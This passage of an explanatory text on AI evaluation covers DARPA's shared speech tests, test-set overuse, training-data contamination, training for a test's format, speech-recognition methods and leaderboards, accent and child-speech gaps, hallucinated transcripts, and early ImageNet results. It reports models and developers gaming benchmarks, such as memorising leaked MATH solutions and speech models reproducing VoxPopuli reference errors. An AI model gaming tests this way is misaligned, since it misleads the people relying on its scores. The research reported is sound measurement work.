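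The letter hurt funding, but ARPA (later DARPA) kept its speech project going until the mid-1970s, then stopped funding such research for about ten years. When Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted the funding in 1986, teams had to work on shared data and accept common scoring. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body with no system of its own to promote, acted as referee. Notes published by the Linguistic Data Consortium cover five rounds of tests between March 1987 and October 1989. The early tasks were limited to sentences read aloud on restricted subjects. The consortium was founded in 1992 because a lack of shareable data was holding researchers back, as Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*.

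### How a shared score produces progress

A common score lets a funder judge work without understanding it in detail or trusting the person who did it. DARPA's managers could see whose error rate was falling without needing an opinion on hidden Markov models, and they could show their superiors that the funding was producing results.

Shared test sets also help good methods spread. When two teams test on the same recordings, easier speech can't explain why one has a lower error rate, so its method is a more likely explanation and the other team has a reason to copy it. Many groups joined the DARPA tests without any funding because taking part was so useful. Shared data also makes it easier for newcomers to start, because they can rebuild a known system and change one thing.

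Automatic scoring makes it practical to try a small change, keep it if the score improves, and repeat. Researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Liberman's summary of the experience is that error falls by a roughly fixed percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements, until it approaches a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. One can write this as

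*e*(*t*) = *a* + (*e*₀ − *a*) × (1 − *r*)^*t*

where *e*₀ is the starting error, *a* the floor, *r* the yearly reduction and *t* the number of years. With invented figures of 40% for the start, 5% for the floor and 15% for the reduction, the error after ten years is about 12%. No single year would have looked like a breakthrough.

Using the same test items also makes small gains easier to detect. Suppose system A gets 440 of 10,000 items wrong and system B gets 500 wrong. If they took separate tests of that size, the difference of 60 would be about two standard errors, which is borderline. If they took the same test and both failed on the same 400 items, the comparison would depend only on the 40 items that A alone got wrong and the 100 that B alone got wrong. If the systems were equally good, the standard error of the difference would be about √140, or 12, so a gap of 60 would be very unlikely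 to arise by chance.

It's harder to say how much of the progress the tests caused. AAAI's preview of Liberman and Wayne's history of the DARPA programmes attributes the progress to clear numerical goals, years of steady funding and the common task method, along with growing data and computing power. These factors were present at the same time, so the history can't separate their effects, and Wayne was not a neutral judge because the history covers Wayne's own programme. IBM had developed its statistical approach in the 1970s, before the tests began. The tests probably did more to persuade other groups to adopt such methods than to produce the original ideas.

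Nor does winning a competition guarantee that anyone will use the result. Netflix never put the winning algorithm into service.

### What a single score leaves out

Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a shared test for speech recognition, compared more than 60 systems from 18 organisations on 11 datasets in November 2025. On long recordings, OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 had a word error rate of 6.43%, slightly lower than the 6.68% of Nvidia's Parakeet CTC 1.1B. But Parakeet was about 40 times as fast, so it may well be the better choice for a company with a large archive of recordings. Hugging Face therefore reports speed as well as error rate.

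The scoring program can be wrong too. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found that a widely used program for scoring mathematical answers gave the benchmark's reference solutions only about 70%. After they worked with the program's developers to fix it, the reference solutions scored 100%.

### Using one test set too often

Competitors can learn about a hidden test set from their scores alone. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and somebody submits 1,000 sets of random answers. By chance, about half the sets will score slightly above 50% and half slightly below. The competitor reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so that nearly all the sets are now slightly better than chance on this test. For each question, the competitor then gives the answer that most of the sets give. With *k* submissions and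 *n* questions, and *k* much smaller than *n*, the expected score is about

50% + 32% × √(*k* / *n*)

which here is 60%. On new questions the same method would score 50%. The gain grows at the worst-case rate from the previous section, √(*k* / *n*), and it requires no knowledge of the task at all.

Even researchers who have no intention of cheating can mildly overfit to a test set by submitting twenty versions of a system and publishing the best result. The harm is usually much smaller than the worst case. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* examines one reason, which is that competing systems make many of the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions give far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a high score by luck. The best way to measure the harm is to build a new test set using the original procedure and see how far scores fall, as researchers later did for ImageNet.

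### Test answers in the training data

Large language models brought a more direct problem, called contamination, because the text collected from the internet to train them may include the test itself. To measure its effect, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small language models, with 34 to 344 million weights, on text to which they had added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with worked solutions.

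Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test scored about as badly as models that had never seen it. With around 100 copies, scores rose to nearly perfect. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero. The models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics they could apply to other problems.

Models also reproduced memorised answers less reliably when they picked each token at random according to its probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. Random picking roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. This may be because small chances of error add up over a long answer. By a rough calculation, a model with a 99.4% chance of picking each memorised token correctly reproduces a 100-token solution without error 55%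 of the time, but a 400-token one only 9% of the time. In one comparison with 316 copies, random picking lowered accuracy by about 45% on short solutions and by nearly 100% on those of 400 tokens.

These models were too small to solve the problems without having seen them, so the experiment isolates memorisation. It doesn't measure how many points a leak adds for a model that could already solve most of the problems. The results suggest that one or two stray copies affect the score less than one might fear, although larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

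Developers can search their training data for test items. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and items with similar meanings. Outsiders usually can't repeat such a check because companies rarely publish their training data.

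### Training for the form of the test

A developer can remove every test item from the training data and still prepare a model for the test, by training it on thousands of similar questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied how much this matters. They took 56 models that had been through pretraining only, and compared those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding question-and-answer material to pretraining. They fitted

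accuracy = chance level + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θ* × *N*

where *C* is the computation used in pretraining, *c* is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The number *θ* is therefore the newer models' lead over older ones that used the same amount of computation.

The lead was 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice questions, both leads shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant.

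Contamination could have explained the original leads, so they also varied the question format. In a multiple-choice test, the model is given all the options and picks a letter. In a "cloze" test, it is given only the question, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) normally use the cloze format.

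| Test | Gap between newer and older models, cloze | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, multiple choice, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

A gap between newer and older models appeared on ARC and HellaSwag when the researchers rewrote the tests as multiple choice. Leaked copies of the usual versions can't easily explain this gap. The newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions, and did not necessarily know more.

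The researchers estimated that, for a given amount of computation, the apparent progress since November 2023 shrank to about a sixth of its size when models were equally prepared for the test. Someone who read the MMLU scores as a measure of knowledge would therefore have greatly overestimated how much better the newer training methods were. AI could still have been improving overall, since developers were also using more computation, and skill at answering questions is useful in itself.

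Researchers disagree about whether the practice is wrong. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls it "biased overtraining" and treats it as a form of cheating, alongside contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to altitude training by runners, which the organisers of the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City did not ban. Their view seems more workable, since no clear line separates preparing for a test from teaching a useful skill. But if a developer doesn't disclose the practice, readers can't interpret the score.

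### What the remedies can fix

New questions address both leaks and overuse, at least until they too are leaked or overused. The MATH experiment showed how completely reworded problems can expose memorisation. Some organisers, such as those of the annual WMT translation evaluation, regularly issue new editions. But new questions in the same format do not stop developers from training systems for that format.

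A private test set, like those DARPA's referee used, keeps the answers off the internet. Keeping a test private is harder when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the testers have to send their questions there and trust the company not to keep them.

Limits on submissions slow the overuse of a test set. In the random-answer example, cutting submissions from 1,000 to 10 reduces the expected gain from 10 points to 1. Limits probably make less difference to honest teams, which would gain less from extra submissions. Limits don't stop a developer from training on leaked answers.

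Of these remedies, only equal fine-tuning addresses training for the form of the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested it by giving some older models extra training, which created leads of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. They then gave every model the same training, and the leads disappeared. The method requires access to a model's weights or a fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't apply it to every commercial system.

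Organisers can also make the task harder once systems do well on it. DARPA's managers moved from vocabularies of about 1,000 words to as many as 64,000, and Hugging Face added long recordings and more languages because most speech benchmarks used English clips of under 30 seconds. A harder test can distinguish between good systems again, but its scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. An error rate of 10% on the new task may mean better technology than 5% on the old one, and the only way to tell is to run the same system on both.

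## Speech recognition

Speech recognition has used the statistical framework since the 1970s and regular shared tests since the 1980s, so its error rates have been recorded for longer than those of most AI tasks. Engineers have since replaced nearly every step between the sound and the text, though the first step has changed least.

### From sound to numbers

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, typically 16,000 a second for speech recognition. The raw list is hard to use because shifting a recording by a fraction of a millisecond changes the numbers without changing the words. Engineers therefore cut the recording into overlapping frames about 25 milliseconds long, with a new frame starting every 10 milliseconds, and calculate how much energy each frame contains at each frequency. They group the frequencies into bands that are wider at higher frequencies, roughly matching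 how human hearing becomes less precise there, and take the logarithm of the energy in each band.

The result is a log-mel spectrogram, often with 80 numbers per frame. Older systems compressed each frame to about 13 numbers and added their rates of change, for a total of 39. The Transcribe model that Cohere (2026) released in March still starts from a log-mel spectrogram.

### Hidden Markov models

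In the noisy-channel formula, the acoustic model gives the probability of these frames given a sequence of words. A hidden Markov model calculates this by treating each word as a chain of speech sounds and each sound as a chain of about three states, for its beginning, middle and end. "Cat" has three sounds, so it has nine states. At each frame the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, and the state determines which acoustic features are likely. The states are "hidden" because the recording contains only the features.

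For a path through the states *s*₁, *s*₂, … and features *x*₁, *x*₂, …, the probability is the product over all frames *t* of

P(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁) × P(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

Summing this product over every possible path gives the probability of the recording given the words. The first factor allows for fast and slow speakers. If the probability of remaining in a state from one frame to the next is 0.9, the state lasts ten frames on average, or a tenth of a second, but it can last two frames or thirty.

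The second factor came from a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves:

P(*x* | *s*) = Σₖ *c*ₖ × N(*x*; *μ*ₖ, *v*ₖ)

Here *c*ₖ is the weight of the *k*th curve, *μ*ₖ its centre and *v*ₖ its spread. One curve might fit the vowel in "cat" spoken in a deep voice, and another might fit the same vowel in a high voice. A sound also changes with the sounds around it, so engineers gave each sound different states for different contexts, and a large system had thousands of states.

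The hidden Markov model assumes that neighbouring frames of audio are independent of each other once the state is known. This is false, because a speaker's accent and the room's echo affect every frame. But the assumption made the calculations tractable, and no other method worked better for about thirty years.

### The switch to deep networks in 2012

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM jointly reported the results of replacing the Gaussian mixtures with deep neural networks while keeping the rest of the system. The network took in several neighbouring frames at once and gave the probability of each state given their features. The hidden Markov model needs the probability of the features given the state, so they used Bayes' theorem and divided each output by how common the state was. Without that division, the system would favour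 silence, which takes up a large share of most recordings.

One test used Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers on assigned topics. With 309 hours of training speech, the word error rate (WER) fell from 27.4% with Gaussian mixtures to 18.5% with a deep network. A Gaussian system needed about 2,000 hours to reach 18.6%, so on this test changing the method reduced error about as much as using more than six times the data. The gain was smaller on YouTube videos, where WER fell from 52.3% to 47.6%.

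The signers of the 2015 letter would have known these results. They fit the letter's explanation, since the networks needed both large collections of transcribed speech and fast processors. Four groups also got the same result on shared tests, which made the finding hard to dismiss.

### Training on whole recordings

The 2012 systems still needed a label for every 10-millisecond frame of speech, which ordinary transcripts don't provide, so engineers first ran an older Gaussian system to produce the labels. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Alex Graves and colleagues had introduced in 2006, removes the need for them. The network gives each frame a probability for every letter and for a "blank". To turn a sequence of frame outputs into text, one merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. A blank between the two *l*s in "hello" keeps them from merging.

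Many frame sequences produce the same text, and CTC adds up their probabilities. Suppose a recording of "at" has three frames, and the network gives these probabilities:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| t | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| blank | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If "–" stands for the blank, five sequences reduce to "at": aat, att, at–, a–t and –at. Their probabilities are 0.126, 0.126, 0.036, 0.168 and 0.063, which add up to 0.519. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that sum, so gradient descent raises the probability of the right text without anyone labelling which frame contains the *t*. An efficient algorithm computes the sum for long recordings, which have too many sequences to list. Baidu trained its recogniser, Deep Speech 2, this way.

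CTC chooses each frame's output independently of the others, given the audio. It therefore has no built-in way to make the second half of a spelling agree with the first, so engineers often add a separate language model. In an encoder–decoder network, the encoder turns the frames into a sequence of vectors, and the decoder writes the transcript one token at a time. Each prediction depends on the tokens already written and on a weighted average of the encoder's vectors, with weights that shift along the recording as the text grows. The decoder is in effect a language model that also uses the audio. It can use the preceding words to choose between "ate" and "eight", but it can also produce fluent text when the audio contains little information.

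### Whisper and training on the web's audio

By the late 2010s, the best systems did extremely well on LibriSpeech, a test made from audiobooks, after training on about 960 hours of similar audiobooks. In 2022, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI collected a much more varied set of 680,000 hours of internet audio with transcripts people had posted. They filtered out transcripts that looked machine-made and trained an ordinary encoder–decoder network called Whisper on 30-second pieces. Marker tokens specify the language and whether the decoder should transcribe or translate.

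On clean LibriSpeech recordings, Whisper had a WER of 2.7%, the same as a leading older model trained on LibriSpeech itself. On a range of other English tests, Whisper averaged 12.8% and the older model 29.3%, a difference that the LibriSpeech results alone would not have shown. The result is some of the best evidence for the letter's emphasis on data, because Whisper's network design was deliberately conventional.

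Whisper is still widely used. In March 2026, about a third of the open models on Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard used Whisper's encoder or design.

### Speech encoders joined to language models

Many recent systems replace the decoder with a pretrained large language model (LLM). A small connecting network passes the encoder's vectors to the LLM, which predicts the transcript as a continuation of them. Six of the ten most accurate systems in Hugging Face's March ranking worked this way. Most of their encoders were Conformers, which use convolution to detect patterns lasting a few frames and a Transformer's attention to find connections across the whole recording. A pretrained LLM evidently isn't essential, since the most accurate system in the ranking, Cohere's, pairs a large Conformer with a small Transformer decoder that didn't start as an LLM.

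When an LLM is prompted to transcribe speech, the wording of the prompt can be a new source of error. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with ten differently worded instructions that all asked for a plain transcript. The wording made almost no difference for English, but for Chinese children's speech the standard deviation of the error rate across the ten wordings was 46 percentage points.

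### What word error rate counts

Word error rate (WER) is the smallest number of word changes needed to turn the system's transcript into the reference transcript, divided by the number of words in the reference.

Word error rate (WER) gives every error the same weight, whatever its consequences. Suppose a user says "delete the last file" and the system writes "delete all the last files". It has inserted "all" and substituted "files" for "file", so it has made two errors on four spoken words, a WER of 50%. The transcripts "delete a last file" and "delete the first file" would each have a WER of 25%, but only the second would delete the wrong file.

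The score also depends on formatting rules. Before scoring, Hugging Face removes punctuation, capitalization and filler words such as "um", and converts "zero" to "0", so that a system doesn't lose points for style. Tay and colleagues point out that a filler or a half-finished word sometimes carries meaning, so which transcript is correct depends on what it is for.

A newer test measures some of what WER misses. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes 300 recordings of workplace speech containing 1,482 values that software would need exactly, such as phone numbers and file paths. Whisper Large v3 and Nvidia's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had a WER near 10% on these recordings, but Whisper's transcripts preserved 87.3% of the values and Parakeet's 78.8%. An LLM judges whether each value can be recovered, which adds some error, but a gap of 8.5 points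 is large for two systems with nearly the same WER.

### The parity claims on Switchboard

In October 2016, Wayne Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system, which combined the outputs of several neural networks, had reached human parity in transcribing conversational speech. Their test set, from 2000, consisted of Switchboard conversations between strangers and CallHome calls between friends and relatives. To measure human performance, they added the recordings to the weekly workload of Microsoft's professional transcribers without comment. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected it.

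In March 2017 George Saon and colleagues at IBM reported a lower error rate for their system on Switchboard, but concluded that nobody had reached human parity. To measure human performance, they hired three transcribers, had a fourth person check the work, and used the best of the three results.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's human transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
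| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best human transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |

The dispute is mainly about what "human" performance means. Microsoft measured professionals doing a routine job, while IBM measured the best result from professionals working carefully. Both comparisons are reasonable. A firm deciding whether to replace its transcription service needs Microsoft's figure, but something closer to IBM's is better for judging whether machines understand speech as well as people can.

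By the stricter standard, the gap on Switchboard was already small, and it closed in August 2017, when Microsoft reported a 5.1% error rate with a new system. On CallHome, however, IBM's best transcriber made about a third fewer errors than IBM's system, so the claim of parity in "conversational speech" looks much weaker for calls between people who know each other.

Even the Switchboard result needs qualification. That part of the test has about 21,000 words, so Microsoft's lead of 0.1 points in 2016 amounted to around 20 words. Saon and colleagues also noted that 36 of its 40 speakers appear in the training data. The systems were therefore tested mostly on voices they had trained on, which may help explain why they did so much better there than on CallHome. Still, whichever human baseline is used, the error rate fell by more than two-thirds in five years, from 18.5% in 2012.

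### The Open ASR Leaderboard in 2026

On 27 March 2026 Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 86 systems from 26 organisations. The main ranking averages WER over eight English test sets, cut into pieces of up to 30 seconds. Cohere's model led with 5.42%, followed by Zoom's Scribe v1 with 5.47% and IBM's Granite Speech 4.0 1B with 5.52%. A selection shows how much the order depends on the purpose:

| System | WER, short recordings | WER, long recordings | Speed on short recordings |
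|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42% | 9.73% | 525 times real time |
| Nvidia Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63% | 11.2% | 418 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83% | 7.32% | Not given |
| Nvidia Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 6.32% | 10.7% | 3,330 |
| Nvidia Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 7.40% | 12.9% | 2,730 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 7.44% | 11.2% | 146 |

ElevenLabs' commercial system ranked seventh on short recordings but first on long ones. The decoder in the fast Parakeet TDT model predicts each token's duration as well as the token itself, so it can skip frames. Covering more languages usually made models somewhat less accurate in English. When Nvidia extended its Canary 1B model from 4 languages to 25, the model's English word error rate rose from 6.50% to 7.15%.

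Error rates also vary widely around the average of about 5%. Cohere's self-reported WER is 1.25% for clean audiobooks and 10.84% for companies' earnings calls.

The newest result is in *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* (Faisal, 2026), which reports that Cohere's second model, released on 7 December, averages 4.39%. It ranks first among open models and third overall, behind two commercial services. The article lists Cohere's first model at 6.26%, up from 5.42% in March, most likely because Hugging Face has since added harder tests, including Voice Code Bench. The tests on long recordings seem to have become harder too, since the score of Whisper Large v3 rose from 6.43% in November 2025 to 11.2% in March with no change to the model. The March and December averages are therefore not comparable, but on the December tests the new model makes about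 30% fewer errors than the old one, a large improvement for nine months.

Error rates also differ in other rankings. The firm Artificial Analysis ranked StepAudio 3 ASR, from the Chinese company StepFun, first on its index in September, with a word error rate of 1.7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026).

### Short gaps of noise

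Tay and colleagues, who work at the voice AI company Boson AI, built a benchmark called WildASR to find out which conditions cause recognisers to fail. They took real recordings in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, damaged them in one way at a time, and ran seven systems on them, including Whisper Large v3, GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Pro. These are the average English error rates:

| Change to the recording | Conversation | Reading aloud |
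|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 4.1% |
| Landline telephone | 20.5% | 10.4% |
| Distant microphone | 26.0% | 15.8% |
| Overloaded microphone | 30.6% | 15.6% |
| Echoing room | 31.9% | 9.5% |
| Short gaps of noise | 87.6% | 6.7% |

For the last row, the researchers inserted three or five bursts of steady noise between stretches of speech. Each burst lasted 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, so the noise totaled at most two seconds, and it covered none of the words. The average error on conversations more than quadrupled.

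A typical system did not necessarily get seven words in eight wrong, because one system that inserts a great deal of text nobody spoke can considerably raise an average of seven systems. Such insertions must have occurred in Japanese and Korean conversations, where the same gaps raised average error to about 140%. The effect also varied widely. The gaps raised error on Chinese conversations only from 14.6% to 24.9%, and on English read aloud they did less harm than a telephone line. Tay and colleagues suggest that conversation is generally harder because it varies more, but that hardly explains why the gaps were so destructive in conversation and nearly harmless in speech read aloud.

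People who transcribed samples from the benchmark had an average error rate of 4.7%, so most of the speech is intelligible. This figure covers the whole benchmark, not just the noise gaps. Several of the seven systems now have successors, which may do better. The first row of the table shows a more durable finding, that even with undamaged recordings, the error rate was almost five times as high for conversation as for reading aloud.

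### Reproducing a benchmark's mistakes

Boson AI and Hume AI both sell voice AI, so each has a commercial reason to publish a test that its competitors do badly on. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, a Hume study publicised in August, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) asked whether some systems owe part of their scores to features of the tests. Such benchmark optimisation raises a system's score without making it better at transcribing speech in general.

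The leaderboard average includes VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches whose reference transcripts contain many errors. In one clip the speaker begins "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference leaves out "Thank you", so a system that transcribes those words correctly scores worse on that clip than one that omits them.

The researchers compared 11 open models. They searched for errors in the references by looking for places where four of the models unanimously disagreed with the reference, and found 1,113 errors affecting about 3% of the words. The six models with the best VoxPopuli scores, with word error rates between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18–30% of these errors. The other five, all with word error rates of 6.5% or above, reproduced at most 10%. One of the six was Boson AI's own Higgs Audio.

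The method may favour the four models used to find the errors, all of which rarely copied them. Any such bias may affect the exact percentages, but it probably can't explain the pattern. Lebryk and colleagues reduced the problem by judging each of the four only on errors that the other three had found. Of the errors the method flagged, 93% also appeared in corrections made by people. Whisper, which was not one of the four, also rarely copied the errors.

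Poor hearing can't explain it either, so to speak, because the models could transcribe the missing words in other circumstances. Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, ran the "Thank you" sentence through all 11 models in several voices:

| Voice | Models that dropped "Thank you" |
|---|---|
| Original recording | 6 |
| Synthetic copy of the same speaker | 5 |
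| Synthetic copy of a speaker recorded in 2026 | 1 |
| Generic synthetic voice | 0 |

The words were the same each time, so something in the sound of the benchmark's recordings must have triggered the omission. Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of the original clips also made most of the six models stop copying errors. When the researchers silenced the numbers in LibriSpeech recordings, some of the best-scoring models still wrote the correct number 30–40% of the time. Some numbers can be guessed from context, but several models recovered the numbers less often on newly recorded audiobooks.

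If errors affect 3% of the words, a model that copies 30% of those errors gains roughly 0.9 points on VoxPopuli over a model that copies none, which is a good part of the gap between the two groups. In the March average of eight tests, the gain is about 0.1 points. This is too small to cast doubt on the fall in error since 2012, but it could easily change the order of the first four systems in March, which were only 0.21 points apart.

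The study doesn't establish how the models acquired the behaviour. About 40% of VoxPopuli's test speakers also appear in its training set, but the models copied errors no more often for those speakers than for the rest. Developers may have trained on the test, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it. Most of the six models learned from less than a million hours of speech, whereas Qwen3, which rarely copied errors, learned from 40 million. More varied data may therefore protect against the problem, although a comparison of 11 models can't establish that.

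Hugging Face had already begun to respond in May 2026, when its *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* introduced about 30 hours of private test recordings from two data suppliers. The default ranking still excludes these recordings, partly because the suppliers also sell training data to developers, whose models might then have an advantage. After the Hume study, the leaderboard gained a tab that shows how often each model reproduces VoxPopuli's errors.

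### Unequal error between groups of speakers

In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average WER was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. The gap was similar when the researchers compared identical phrases spoken by both groups, so the language models couldn't be the main cause. They concluded that the acoustic models had learned from too little speech by Black Americans.

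Those products are now obsolete, but the explanation still applies to the tests. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) observes that North American and British English dominate the leaderboard's test sets, so a developer can rise in the ranking without improving on other accents. The leaderboard has since added CORAAL, the collection from which Koenecke's team took its recordings of Black speakers, to its long recordings. In November, Bezzam (2026) announced two more accents in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*.

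Later studies of accented speech have had mixed results. Weilinghoff (2025) found that Whisper could transcribe both Scottish and Nigerian English, though it was slightly less accurate on the Nigerian recordings. In WildASR, the seven systems had error rates of only 2–7% on English with non-native accents. On regional varieties of Mandarin, six of the seven had error rates between 38% and 63%, while Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio had 7.5%. Tay and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen2-Audio's broader Chinese training data. If they are right, the other developers could fix the problem by collecting more. But newer systems have not reliably narrowed the accuracy gap for minority accents of English.

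Children's speech is the clearest remaining weakness. All seven systems had error rates of at least 18% on English-speaking children, but below 3% on speakers over 50. *Benchmarking speech recognition for kids* (Wetstone, 2026) explains that children have different vocal characteristics, are still learning to form sounds, and often shorten words. Whisper's error rate was 3.7% on synthetic children's voices and 21.7% on real children, so synthetic speech is a poor substitute for recordings of children.

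More real data improves recognition of children's speech. DrivenData, a company that runs data science competitions, assembled a large collection of transcribed child speech with funding from the Gates Foundation and trained an open model on it. The model makes about half as many errors as the leading open alternatives, according to DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning*. Its word error rate is 5% for children aged 12 and over, about 10% for ages 5 to 11, and 31% for ages 3 and 4.

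### Text that nobody spoke

A recogniser can also produce whole phrases with no basis in the recording, which researchers call hallucination. In 2024 Koenecke and another group of colleagues examined Whisper's transcripts of about 13,000 short clips of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these could do harm, for example by adding violence to an innocent story or inventing a medical treatment. Whisper was more likely to invent text for clips with longer pauses, and people with aphasia pause more. The researchers also ran the clips that had led to invented text through several competing services and found nothing comparable.

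Invented sentences in 1% of clips barely affect the word error rate (WER), but they can be worse than many ordinary errors because they are fluent and so often harder for a reader to notice than a garbled word.

WildASR suggests that the problem is not limited to Whisper. Tay and colleagues measured how often transcripts contained invented or distorted meaning. On English utterances of fewer than six words, the rate ranged from 21% for GPT-4o Transcribe to 39% for ElevenLabs' Scribe V1, with Whisper near the lower end. These figures aren't comparable with Koenecke's 1%, because Tay and colleagues chose difficult clips and used a broader definition. Comparing the systems on the same clips is more informative, and it shows that the commercial services had no general advantage.

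The cause is probably the decoder's learned model of language. When a recording breaks off mid-sentence, the decoder may complete the sentence because that is the most probable continuation. In the researchers' example, an added ending turns "no I can" into "no I can't". A person reading the transcript may notice the error, but a voice agent passes the text to software that carries out the request, so it could act on the error at once. Tay and colleagues recommend that systems withhold a transcript when their confidence is low. They also propose testing for the level of distortion at which the worst tenth of transcripts begins to deteriorate rapidly, so that engineers know when to make the system ask the user to repeat the request.

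## Image classification

The best-known milestones in image classification come from one benchmark, ImageNet. Researchers have since rebuilt its test set, retested people on it and corrected its labels, which makes it possible to interpret the milestones fairly precisely.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Birchfield explains that each number usually ranges from 0 to 255. A convolutional network takes these numbers as input and outputs a label for the photograph.

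The basic component of a convolutional network is a filter, a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the results. For example, a filter in which each row is −1, 0, 1 detects places where a greyscale image changes from dark to bright, going left to right. On a patch whose columns have brightness 10, 10 and 200, the sum is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570, while on an evenly lit patch it is zero.

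The network slides the filter across the whole image and records the sum at each position, which produces a grid called a feature map. It then usually replaces every negative number in the map with zero. This operation, called a rectifier, supplies the nonlinear function required between layers.

Reusing one filter across the whole image greatly reduces the number of weights. A 3-by-3 filter over three colours has 27 weights, while a unit connected to every number in a 224-by-224 colour image would need 150,528. Reusing the filter also lets a network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner detect it in the others.

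Gradient descent, not a person, sets the filters' weights. In the first layer, most filters become detectors for edges and textures, as He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) note in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. Filters in the second layer work on the first layer's feature maps, so they can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers can respond to parts of objects and whole objects.

The network shrinks the maps between some layers. Max-pooling does this by keeping only the largest number in each small block, such as 2 by 2, so a small shift of the object often makes no difference. Designers typically double the number of filters whenever they halve the maps' width and height. In one standard 34-layer network, the final maps are 7 by 7, but there are 512 of them.

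That network averages each of the 512 maps to a single number and computes 1,000 weighted sums of the averages, one for each class. Softmax turns these scores *z* into probabilities:

P(class *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If there were only three classes, with scores of 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

### ImageNet and its yearly contest

ImageNet is a collection of photographs arranged according to WordNet, a database of English word meanings. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it had 14.2 million images covering 21,841 concepts by August 2014. Its creators gathered candidate pictures from Flickr and other search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to pick out those that showed the concept.

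The ImageNet contest began in 2010 with 1,000 of ImageNet's classes and nearly 1.5 million images. PASCAL VOC, an older contest, had 20 classes and about 20,000 images that year. ImageNet teams trained their models on about 1.2 million labelled images and submitted guesses for a test set, usually of 100,000 images, whose labels the organisers kept hidden.

Each image has one official label, even if it shows several objects. The main score was therefore top-5 error, which counts an answer as wrong only if the official label is not among the system's five guesses. If a photo shows a desk, a keyboard and a mouse, the system can name all three without having to guess which one is the official label. The extra guesses also make some hard distinctions trivial. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a system that recognises a turtle can list all five without telling them apart.

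| Year | Winner | Approach | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs and partners | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
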